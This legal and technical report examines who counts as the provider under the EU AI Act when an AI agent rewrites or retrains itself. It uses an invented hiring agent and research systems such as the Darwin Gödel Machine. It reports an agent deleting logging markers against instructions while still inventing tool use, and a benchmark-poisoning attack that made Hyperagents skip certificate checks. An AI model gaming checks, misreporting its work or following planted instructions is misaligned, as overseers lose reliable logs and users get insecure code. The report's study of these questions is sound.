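# Who counts as the developer of an AI system that substantially redesigns itself

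## Why the law needs a named developer, and how an agent can change itself

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks over many steps, calling on other programs when needed. Some agents can also alter themselves by rewriting their own instructions, adding tools, or retraining their underlying model. AI laws place most of their duties on whoever developed a system. The European Union's AI Act calls this party the "provider", which is the person or body that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. American laws usually use the term "developer", and each defines it differently. These laws are written on the assumption that somebody made the system and that somebody made any later changes to it, but the second part may not be true of an agent that modifies itself.

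The AI Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which are those in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, and those that form a safety part of certain regulated products. According to the European Commission's published answers on the Act, the provider of such a system must put it through a conformity assessment (a check, before release, that it meets the Act's requirements), register it in an EU database, run a quality management system, keep the documentation for ten years, keep the logs, and correct any problems. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must also evaluate those models and report serious incidents.

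The high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act after technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which made compliance harder than expected. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date applies to hiring tools.

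Every item on the Commission's list needs a person to carry it out. An authority that wants a faulty system off the market has to send the order to someone, and someone has to pay any fine. The Council of the EU's text of the Act makes the same point in its recitals, the numbered reasons that open it. Recital 71 ties record-keeping to traceability, since nobody can check a system's compliance without knowing how its maker built and tested it. Recital 82 calls for a person established in the Union who can answer the authorities "under all circumstances", so foreign providers must appoint a representative there.

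Recital 79 of the Act places responsibility on a specific natural or legal person, the provider, whether or not that person designed the system. The scheme therefore does not fail merely because an agent designed its own changes and no human wrote the code.

The problem starts with the rules for transferring duties. If the first maker kept its duties forever, its tests would soon be out of date and it would be responsible for work it never saw, while the company that knew what had changed would owe nothing. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) traces the AI Act's term for such a change, substantial modification, to older rules for machinery, where the test is whether a change that the manufacturer did not foresee creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Under the AI Act, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that makes a substantial modification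 to a high-risk system becomes its provider. The first provider is no longer considered the provider of that specific system, but the European Commission's *Article 25* page shows that it must generally still help its successor by supplying technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing.

This works well enough when a workshop refits a machine or a software company retrains a model, because the change brings in a new person who can take on the duties. When the agent makes the change, there is no such person, because the Act requires a provider to be a natural or legal person and an agent is neither. The duties can stay where they were, or they can pass to someone who didn't make the change but is connected to it in some other way, such as by having permitted it or paid for the computers.

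### Model makers, agent builders and deployers

Several companies are usually involved in making and running one agent. A model maker trains the general-purpose model. An agent builder adds a scaffold (the prompts, code, tools and memory that turn the model into an agent) and sells the result. A deployer then uses the agent under its own authority, often on computers owned by yet another company. One company can fill two or all three of these roles.

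Knowledge of an agent and control over it are split among several parties, and no party has all of either. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem, an older term. They note that model makers tend to have the expertise and the money, while builders and deployers know the setting in which the agent works, and that a model maker cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only inside a particular agent with particular tools. Suppliers of the tools that agents use often fall outside the Act's main categories. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) also found that, for models below the Act's top risk tier, the Act does not oblige the model maker and downstream companies to tell each other about serious incidents. CERRE allows that lawmakers may have meant to leave responsibility with the parties that have better information, which is a sensible principle but assumes that some party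 has the information.

The roles also depend on the distinction between a model and a system, which the law leaves vague. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews the academic and regulatory definitions and proposes a clearer one. It defines a model as the trained parameters, usually called weights, plus the architecture needed to run them. Weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine how it responds. A system is one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and anything else connected to them. Stored prompts, searchable databases, memory and tools therefore belong to the system, while weights and adapters (small trained add-ons that adjust the weights) belong to the model.

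They based their test on an OECD description in which parameters "usually remain fixed after deployment", but dropped that condition. The weights of an agent that retrains itself every night therefore still count as part of the model.

In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because parts of their system had drawn out the behaviour. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that EU law treats an agent built on another company's model as two regulated objects, the system and the model, and that two different companies may be responsible for them. An agent that edits its prompts changes the system, while one that edits its weights changes both the system and the model.

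### What an agent can change about itself

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes a self-evolving agent from a static one by which of its internal states the agent can modify by itself. The two may contain exactly the same parts. The survey sorts those states into the model, the context (instructions and memory), the tools and the architecture. For questions of responsibility, it helps to treat the procedure by which an agent proposes and accepts further changes as a separate category.

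| Layer, from shallow to deep | Example in a hiring agent | Training involved? | Does the change persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | A note that hires from one agency tend to leave early | No | Yes, while the agent keeps the note and reads it |
| Prompts | A new standing instruction to favour local applicants | No | Yes, if the agent saves it; an instruction given in passing ends with the session |
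| Tool code | A new program that compares CVs with past hires | No | Yes, once the program sits where the agent loads its tools |
| Procedure that proposes changes | A looser test for deciding which edits go live | Usually not | Yes, and it shapes every later change |
| Weights | Retraining on last month's hiring decisions | Yes, apart from rare direct edits | Yes, wherever the new weights replace the old |

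Self-modification differs from an agent's ordinary work in that the changes persist. An agent that hits an error and tries another approach has adapted, but it starts the next task unchanged. *CoEvolve* (2026) describes the field as adapting agents through components that carry over from one task to the next, and research systems already work on most of these components. EvoPrompt evolves prompts, MemEvolve evolves the structure of memory, and AlphaEvolve improves algorithms by changing their code.

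Memory is hard to classify because it can work as an instruction even though it looks like the ordinary data every business system accumulates. If the agent reads the note about that agency before it ranks each applicant, the note works as an instruction, whatever the file is called.

At the procedure layer, a self-improving agent typically runs a loop in which it proposes a change, tests it, and keeps or discards it. If the agent loosens the test, its rankings do not change right away, so someone comparing outputs would find no difference, but edits that would have failed last week now pass. Recital 73 of the AI Act says that human oversight should, where appropriate, include built-in constraints that the system cannot override. An agent that can rewrite its own tool code or acceptance test may be able to edit the files where a builder would put such constraints.

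A deeper change does not always have a larger effect, though. One line in a prompt can shut out every applicant over fifty, while overnight retraining may change nothing noticeable. But retraining uses a lot of computing, which somebody pays for, and it puts the change in the model rather than the system.

### Changes that someone ordered, permitted or never foresaw

Sometimes a person orders a specific change. If a manager tells the agent to add a tool that checks work permits and the agent writes one, most people would readily attribute the change to the manager, just as they would if a contractor had written the tool.

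A person can also give an agent general permission to change itself. The builder ships the agent with self-improvement switched on, or the customer switches it on, and from then on the agent chooses what to alter. This permission can be as broad as write access to everything on the machine, or it can be narrow. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a credit agent that may change only its scaffold (the "harness" of the title), and each change must pass an automatic gate before it takes effect.

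An agent can also change itself in ways nobody foresaw. For example, an agent with permission to install software for one job might use that permission to install a training program and retrain itself. Somebody started the agent and gave it that permission, but no one chose this change or anything much like it.

It is hard to separate changes the builder permitted from changes it did not foresee, because the answer depends on how specifically the change is described. Suppose the builder's manual states that the agent "may write new tools to improve results", and the agent writes a tool that does a different job from the one the builder sold it to do. The builder foresaw that the agent would write tools, but not that it would write this one. This matters legally because the AI Act's definition of substantial modification depends partly on whether the provider foresaw or planned the change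 in its first assessment. The European Commission takes the view that a system's evolution has, in principle, no legal consequences of its own, but that providers of high-risk systems should anticipate it in their risk management. How specifically they have to anticipate it is unsettled, and CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) starts from the observation that modern systems are rarely static.

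### The hiring agent of firms A, B and C

An invented case gives the different laws something common to work on. Firm A trains a general-purpose model with 9×10^25 FLOP and publishes its weights, so that anyone can download and alter them. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training is the usual legal measure of a model's size.) Firm B builds a hiring agent on the model and sells it under its own name. Retailer C buys the agent and runs it on rented computers. After the sale, the agent makes four changes:

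1. It rewrites its own prompts and tools.
2. It writes itself a module that scores C's existing staff for promotion.
3. It fine-tunes its weights every night, meaning that it trains them a little further, with 10^21 FLOP each time.
4. It carries out one reinforcement learning run, which is training by trial and reward, of 1.2×10^25 FLOP.

The amount of compute each change uses matters because several laws set thresholds in FLOP. One night of fine-tuning uses about 1/90,000 of the compute of A's original training, and a full year of nights uses 3.65×10^23 FLOP, or about 0.4 per cent. At that rate, the agent would take about 33 years to match the single run in change 4. That run uses about 13 per cent as much compute as A's original training and raises the total from 9×10^25 to 1.02×10^26 FLOP.

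The costs differ just as much. If a chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for two dollars an hour, a night of fine-tuning costs about $1,400, which could go unnoticed in a retailer's computing bill. The big run costs around $17 million. It is therefore hard to see how nobody foresaw change 4, unless C had given the agent an extraordinary budget and stopped monitoring it. The facts of the other three changes are consistent with an order from C, a general permission in B's design, or nobody having foreseen them.

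Change 2 is less far-fetched than it may look. The agent already reads personal records and ranks people, it can write code, and C's staff files may sit on the same network as the applications. Nannini and colleagues remark in a footnote that a system which modifies "its intended domain of use" with no outside control belongs to science fiction, but the module requires less than that phrase suggests.

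Firm A is the least involved in the retraining. It cannot recall weights it has published, and it cannot see what happens on C's computers. If A must answer for the retrained model, it answers for something it never tested and has a reason to stop publishing weights. But if A is not responsible, the law excludes the firm that perhaps understands the model best.

B's test results and documentation describe the agent as it was on the day of sale. B alone decided how much of itself the agent could edit. B's exposure grows with every customer because each copy can change itself differently. Five hundred buyers could end up with five hundred different agents under B's name, most of them on machines that B cannot inspect.

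C, a retailer of groceries or shoes, has the only copy of the changed agent and probably the only logs, and it can turn the agent off. If the duties passed to C, it would owe an assessment and ten years of documentation for software that nobody on its staff wrote or could easily check, and it might not know it had those duties.

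## Agents that rewrite their own code, from the Darwin Gödel Machine on

The hiring agent's first change, rewriting its own prompts and tools, resembles what some existing research systems do. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves a coding agent (an agent that writes and repairs software) by having it edit its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named it after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries each rewrite on test problems instead.

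### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A run starts from one deliberately simple agent, made up of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Python program, called a scaffold, that has two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them whole. The agent edits only the scaffold, so the model's weights stay as Anthropic trained them.

The system stores the agents it produces in an archive, and each of the 80 rounds begins with a weighted random draw of a parent from that archive. An agent's weight in the draw is

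w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of test tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40 per cent and has no children gets 0.27, so the draw favours the weaker agent by almost three to one. This steers the search towards decent agents that it has not yet explored much, and even a poor agent keeps some chance.

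OpenAI's o1 model, not the parent, chooses what to improve. It reads the parent's code, the record of a task the parent failed and the hidden tests for that task, and then writes one suggestion, phrased as a request to a software engineer. The researchers prompt it for a general improvement rather than a fix for that task. The parent carries out the request on its own code, producing a child agent. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them, but they see no fundamental obstacle to the agent doing the diagnosis as well.

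Testing happens in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, a child first tries 10 tasks, and then 50 more if it can still edit code. If it solves over 40 per cent of those and is one of the two best agents so far, it tries another 140. A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent. About half the children passed. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a rule requiring each child to match its parent's score would have cut off that line. No person approved a change before it entered the archive, although the researchers monitored the scores and the code.

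### What the edits achieved and what they cost

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The edits behind these gains were ones a human engineer might make in an afternoon. They let the agent view and replace part of a file, make several attempts at a task, and use a model to pick the best attempt.

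Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part of the design removed or altered. The Polyglot scores below come from the small set of tasks used in the search, where results are higher than on the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, small set |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive; the latest working agent always edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
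| The best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Comparing the full system with a version in which the starting agent makes every edit shows how much self-improvement contributes. That version gains 19 points on SWE-bench and the full system gains 30, so letting improved agents make the edits adds 11. This split is a rough estimate, since the researchers measured variation between runs only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

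The effect of an edited scaffold also depends on the model inside it. When researchers swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scaffold evolved on SWE-bench raised the score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot hardly helped the two Claude models they tried in it (32.0 to 33.3 per cent, and 35.6 to 36.8). If firm A's model and firm B's self-edited scaffold interact like this, neither firm can predict the agent's behaviour from its own part alone.

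One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, roughly as much as sixteen nights of fine-tuning the hiring agent. Most of the money went to testing. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350, while 60 Polyglot tasks with a cheaper model cost $5. At the Polyglot rate, testing 80 agents would cost about $400.

### What stayed fixed, and who fixed it

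Zhang and colleagues chose among models that Anthropic and OpenAI had trained, wrote o1's instructions, picked the benchmarks, and set the rules for drawing parents and keeping children. The agent could not edit any of this. The archive and the code that draws parents are ordinary software, so an agent could in principle rewrite them too, but the researchers kept them fixed because evolving them might have required far more computing than was available.

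An agent can gain abilities while its weights stay fixed. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that rewriting an agent's scaffold can widen the range of solutions it can reach, although the weights probably still set an upper limit. The jump from 20 to 50 per cent fits that argument, and a regulator who checked only for changes to the weights would have missed it.

In a side experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from reporting tool use that had never happened. The scaffold wrote special markers into the log each time an agent really used a tool, and the researchers checked whether the model was imitating those markers in its own text. One agent reached a perfect score after only two edits by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, but it still invented tool use. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the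 agents, but the agents could edit the code that wrote the markers. This is a reason for caution about any log that an agent keeps of itself.

### Hyperagents, where the editor can edit itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. An agent that gets better at ranking job applicants would not gain that benefit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts two parts into one editable program. A task agent does the job, and a meta agent edits both the task agent and itself. The starting meta agent's only instruction was to modify any part of the codebase. The paper has the same lead author as the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, and the work was done at Meta.

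They tested it on several tasks, with five runs of each. In paper review, where the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper, the median score on unseen papers rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a human-written reviewer program. Some of that gain is trivial, since the starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. In designing rewards for training a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 0.084 to 0.267, about the same gain as the older system's.

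When the researchers froze the meta agent, paper review stayed at 0 and robot training reached only 0.213. When they instead rewrote the older system's instructions by hand for each job, it reached 0.590 and 0.348. The editable meta agent did not score significantly better than that, so it did about as well as a human engineer's tailoring. Its replacement of the engineer is what matters for responsibility, because a person who tailors a system to a new use can be identified for legal purposes.

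The strongest evidence that the editing procedure had improved comes from a transfer test. The researchers took meta agents evolved on paper review and robot training, froze them, and gave them 50 rounds to build a grader for mathematics olympiad solutions. The transferred meta agents raised the score by 0.62. Transferring only the task agents raised it by 0.10, and the starting agents did not raise it. An edit to the procedure can therefore shape later changes in a field that nobody had in mind at the time.

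Some runs also show how quickly behaviour can change. The system had built itself a memory without being prompted, and its notes from one night in January 2026 record that version 55 of the paper reviewer accepted 25 per cent of papers, version 64 accepted 53 per cent and version 66 accepted 94 per cent. Three minutes after the note on version 66, the system wrote another describing a correction. If the hiring agent's standards changed like that, the retailer could go from rejecting three in four applicants to accepting nearly all of them, and back, in one night.

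Zhang and colleagues decided what the agent could change. They did not let it change the evaluator, the tasks, the model, the number of rounds or the method for selecting parents, partly for safety and partly to prevent cheating. In a separate trial, they let it rewrite the selection method, starting from purely random selection. Its method scored 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the researchers' own formula, but none of these differences is statistically significant.

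Someone outside that boundary can still influence the agent. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Roesner and Kohno attacked Hyperagents by planting benchmark tasks that used self-signed security certificates. The meta agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. In this case, the supplier of the test problems had more influence on the change than the agent's owner.

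### A model that retrains itself

The hiring agent's nightly fine-tuning also has a counterpart in research. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which a model writes its own training material. Given a passage of text, the model writes some of its implications, and a training program fine-tunes the model on them using a small adapter. The researchers' software then tests the updated model with questions about the passage, without showing it the text. If the answers have improved, the material becomes an example for training the model to write better material.

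Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the passage alone raised its accuracy only from 32.7 to 33.5 per cent. Fine-tuning it on material it had written itself gave 39.7 per cent, which rose to 47.0 per cent after two rounds of learning to write such material. Material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 per cent. In a second experiment, a tiny model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles and succeeded in 72.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent without the learning stage. That test covered only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew to be solvable.

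The model controls less than the term "self-adapting" suggests. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL's edits consist only of training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. The researchers supplied every passage and its questions, so they also decided what counted as learning. Accuracy on earlier passages fell as updates accumulated. A hiring agent with the same weakness could pass its tests in March and fail them in June solely because of its own routine training.

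### Which parts recent systems change

The survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) sorts recent methods by what each one alters. SEAL changes weights. GEPA rewrites instructions after analyzing records of past runs, ReasoningBank stores strategies from successes and failures, and TRACE revises reusable procedures called skills. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes code, and Hyperagents extends this to the code that produces updates. Some methods change several parts together. RRSI, for example, edits code, instructions, memory and skills around a fixed model. There is therefore at least one working example for every layer in which the hiring agent might change itself.

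The survey also identifies who or what forms each change, which is often not the agent itself. In SEAL, the model forms its own changes, while in GEPA a separate optimiser does. Zhou and colleagues class the Darwin Gödel Machine as a joint case because diagnosis and evaluation from outside the agent guide its edits.

A court may care more about whether an agent changes before or after it is sold. The Darwin Gödel Machine works offline, finishing its search before anyone uses the agent. A company that sold the winning agent would be selling a finished product, and its provider would be easy to identify. ReasoningBank works online, adding to its memory while in use. Live-SWE-agent also works online, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls it the first software agent to evolve its own scaffold, especially its tools, while it runs. The gap in the law arises with online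 systems because they change after the sale.

Even under a strict definition of self-improvement, a person can still be responsible for the system. Pu and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also revise the mechanism that produces their future revisions, and then reuse the revised mechanism. They illustrate this with three versions of a coding agent. The first revises a prompt, the second revises its rule for choosing training examples, and the third revises the procedure that changes such rules. In all three, the objective, the acceptance criteria and the budget stay fixed, and the criteria come from outside the agent.

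Whoever sets the agent's permissions has similar control. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, tested this with small logic programs and no neural network. Feedback on errors cut the average number of checks needed to repair a program from 1,094 to about 10, but it did not increase the number of target programs the agent could reach, which stayed at 2,187. Narrower editing permissions reduced that number to 81. Real agents are far more complicated, but the result supports examining who granted write access, as with the credit agent that may change only its scaffold.

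### AI-written code inside a laboratory

AI companies also use AI to write the software behind their next models, which people sometimes call self-improvement too. In October, the news outlet Decrypt (2026) reported Google DeepMind's figures in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

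That leaves about 12 per cent of changes with no such human part, but it is still clear who the developer is. Google DeepMind gives the AI its tasks, runs it on the company's computers, can halt it, and decides what to release under its own name. This would be true even if the 88 per cent fell to zero. The figure measures how much human work goes into the code, which matters for oversight but has little bearing on who is responsible for the result.

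### Who set the goal, paid, could stop it and accepted the result

A regulator looking into one of the research systems would find the responsible people quickly.

| System | Who set the goal? | Who supplied the computing? | Who could stop it? | Who accepted the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The researchers, by choosing benchmarks | Anthropic and OpenAI ran the models for a fee; the project had public, charitable and corporate support | The researchers, who also set time limits and confined the agents to a sandbox | An automatic rule that the researchers wrote |
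| Hyperagents | The researchers, by choosing tasks and scores | Anthropic and OpenAI ran the models; Meta hosted the project | The researchers, who also capped computing and cut off general internet access | An automatic rule that the researchers wrote |
| SEAL | The MIT researchers, by supplying questions with each passage | The MIT team, with US Army, US Air Force and MIT-IBM funding | The MIT team | An automatic reward that the researchers defined |

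In each case one team holds every role, though it supplies only part of the computing. Nobody reviewed each change, but a named group wrote the rule for accepting changes and watched the run. In the hiring agent's case, different companies hold these roles. Firm B wrote the acceptance test, while retailer C pays for the computers and can shut the agent down. C may not know that the test exists.

All three are research systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine's team never deployed its agents in real development work and discouraged anyone from running them outside a sandbox. The Hyperagents team worked under human oversight, on tasks it had chosen. But all three teams published their code, so a company like B could build a product on that code without involving them.

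Released products already change themselves in shallow ways. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, for example, modify their own memory by saving notes about a user to read in later conversations. There is little public evidence of products that rewrite their own scaffold or retrain their own weights while customers use them. A Darwin-style loop costs little on easy tasks, so cost is a weak explanation, at least for scaffolds. A more likely obstacle is that the loop needs a score that somebody trusts. Coding benchmarks come with tests that show whether a program works, but a retailer may wait a year to learn whether it hired the right person.

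## A hiring agent that changes itself under the EU's high-risk rules

Firm B's hiring agent is a high-risk system from the day B sells it, with B as the provider and retailer C as the deployer. The provider's identity is less clear once the agent rewrites its prompts and tools (change 1), adds a module that scores C's staff for promotion (change 2) and retrains itself every night (change 3).

Article 3(23) of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a substantial modification as "a change to an AI system" after release that meets certain conditions, regardless of who or what made the change. But Article 25 passes a provider's duties to another party only if "they make" the modification. An agent's edit can therefore meet the definition without triggering the transfer.

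### Which of the changes are substantial

An edit is a substantial modification if B did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose that B assessed. The requirements cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page is looser, requiring only that a change "may affect" compliance, as a new operating system or software architecture might. Under the recital, the changed system counts as a new AI system and needs a new conformity assessment.

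*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives a detailed account of where the line might fall. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, wrote it for the think tank CERRE. Several CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or gave input to the series it belongs to. The views are Schnurr's own, but companies like these would benefit from some of his recommendations, such as keeping routine updates outside the definition.

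Schnurr suggests three signs that a change affects compliance: the system gains functions that bring new or greater risks, its performance at its job changes significantly, or its bias, robustness or interpretability changes significantly. Schnurr also sorts changes into four layers, which are applied to the hiring agent in the right-hand column below.

| Layer | Schnurr's examples | What the hiring agent might do |
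|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning on different data, training on new human feedback, unlearning | Retrain itself every night |
| System | New tools or data sources, agent scaffolding, prompts that unlock new abilities | Rewrite its prompts and tools; add the promotion module |
| Safeguards | Reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails, changed safety thresholds | Remove a filter that hides applicants' ages |
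| Organisation | Changes to human oversight, to who monitors the system or to who controls it | Send out rejections without waiting for a manager's approval |

Whether a change is substantial depends on what it does, not only on which layer it alters. When the agent rewrites its prompts and tools, one edit may only tidy up how it reads dates, which does not affect compliance. Another may tell the agent to favour local applicants, which probably does affect compliance because it changes which groups get interviews.

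EU product guidance suggests that a change is not substantial merely because it makes B's technical documentation inaccurate. The guidance treats updating the documentation as a consequence of a modification, to the extent that the modification has an impact. On a very literal reading of the rules, every new tool would affect compliance by making the documentation inaccurate, so nearly every edit would be substantial.

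The promotion module closely resembles Schnurr's main example, in which a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's human resources department later reconfigures it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeding in performance reviews and attendance records and adding a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr concludes that these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. The Act lists evaluating staff for promotion as a separate high-risk use, and Schnurr thinks a shift from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial.

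In Schnurr's example, a human resources department decided on the change, whereas here the agent did. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", as set out in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The agent does not change these documents when it writes a new module, so on a strict reading the intended purpose is still hiring, and scoring staff is a use outside it. This hardly matters for change 2, because the module also affects compliance by scoring staff with code that B never tested and records that B never checked.

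Nightly retraining is harder to classify. Schnurr gives four variants of the retailer example and does not settle any of them:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the model periodically on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift results between demographic groups.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page.
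- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly changes the system's accuracy.

The periodic retraining closely resembles what the hiring agent does, and a single night of it is unlikely to count as a substantial modification. The Act also exempts learning that the provider described and assessed in advance, so much depends on what B's original paperwork covers. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically between a broad initial assessment, which can cover many later changes, and a narrow one, which leaves more reassessment to whoever is responsible later.

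### Who makes a change that no person wrote

Under Article 25(1)(b), only a "distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party" can take over B's duties by making a substantial modification. The agent cannot be the "other third-party", since it cannot be a provider. The "agency" that Article 3(3) includes among possible providers is a public agency, not a software agent. B, as the original provider, is not on the Article 25(1) list, so if B makes the change, it remains the provider.

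C may have made the modification by running the agent, just as a person who uses a saw to build a shelf is the one who made the shelf. C uses the agent under its own authority, can turn it off and pays for the computers the agent retrains on. This argument is convincing if a manager at C told the agent to write the promotion module.

It is much less convincing if C only used the agent as B sold it. Ordinary use would then turn a deployer into a provider, and the Act's lighter rules for deployers would rarely apply to anyone who bought a self-changing system. Under Article 25(2), B could also shed its duties as a provider by selling an agent that rewrites itself within a week.

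One could also argue that B made the modification by designing the agent to change. B decided which files the agent could edit, wrote the test that edits must pass, and perhaps advertised self-improvement as a feature. A change that B planned can still be a substantial modification, because Article 3(23) excludes only what B foresaw or planned in its initial conformity assessment. If B planned for the agent to write tools but never assessed what those tools might do, the exclusion does not apply.

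The argument against B is weaker when a change differs greatly from anything B designed. Suppose the agent has permission to install software and uses that permission to set up a training program that B never supplied. B's design made this possible, but that isn't quite the same as B making the change.

Finally, perhaps no third party made the modification, and B remains the provider of a system that now needs a new assessment. The wording supports this reading quite well. Both the definition and Recital 128 cover a change regardless of who made it. Article 25(2) releases B only "where the circumstances referred to in paragraph 1 occur", and those circumstances require a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party to have done something. If none of them did, B stays the provider. Under the Act, providers are also expected to keep collecting and reviewing experience from systems in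 use after the sale.

One practical argument against this result is that B cannot easily assess every changed copy on its customers' computers. There is also a legal argument. If the changed agent counts as a new AI system, somebody must have put it into service. B never supplied that version to anyone, whereas C was the first to use it, and under the Act "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. However, a provider must also put the system into service under its own name or trademark, and the agent still carries B's.

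On the text, B has the weaker case. Whether B made the change or nobody did, B remains the provider. C becomes the provider only if someone at C did more than use the product as sold. No official guidance confirms this, but it gives the following results for a substantial modification:

| How the change came about | Likely provider afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A manager at C ordered it | C | C made the change and used the agent as a tool |
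| C gave the agent permissions that B's instructions ruled out | Probably C | C did not choose the edit, but it removed the limit that would have stopped it |
| B sold the agent with self-improvement switched on | B | C only used the product as sold |
| Nobody foresaw it | B | No third party made the change, so Article 25(2) does not release B |

The promotion module could move from one row to another over time. It affects nobody until someone uses its scores. If the agent writes the module in March and a manager at C starts using its scores to promote people in June, C has adopted a new use, even though it did not write the code. C would then have trouble arguing that it had made no choice. In contrast, nightly retraining affects the next morning's rankings without anyone at C deciding anything.

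### What follows for the three firms

B might try to use its sales contract to make each customer the provider of whatever the agent becomes. But Article 25(1) mentions contractual arrangements only in point (a), which covers a party that puts its own name or trademark on someone else's system, and not in point (b), which covers substantial modification. A contract could therefore determine which firm bears the cost, but probably not which firm the authorities hold responsible.

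If C becomes the provider, B stops being the provider of C's copy but remains the provider of its other customers' copies. B must still help C, and the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 made breaches of this duty subject to fines. A provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system", but this exception doesn't fit an agent that was high-risk from the start.

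The hiring agent could change itself enough at night to move the duties without anyone at either firm knowing. When a person makes such a change, at least that person knows about it. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a party that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and considers it unclear whether providers have to monitor how customers use their systems.

Firm A, which published the underlying model, does not become the provider of the hiring agent through any of these changes. It may still have obligations under Article 25(4), as amended, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. The exception for free and open-source tools and components does not cover general-purpose models, so A would seem to need an agreement with B even though anyone can download its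 weights. If C, the shoe retailer, became the provider, it would also need an agreement with A, and might have to negotiate one without ever having dealt with A before.

### A purpose that nobody chose

Article 25(1)(c) covers systems that were not high-risk when they reached the market. If a deployer or other third party modifies the intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, that party becomes the provider. This does not apply to B's agent, which was already high-risk, but it would matter if C had bought a general office assistant that later began ranking job applicants.

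According to Schnurr, a company that builds a CV-filtering tool on a general-purpose system becomes a provider because it has changed the system's purpose, even if it has not altered the system technically. The answer is less clear when human resources staff rank candidates themselves but ask the system to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees. If this counted as a change of purpose, many ordinary deployers would become providers of high-risk systems, which Schnurr thinks could conflict with the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

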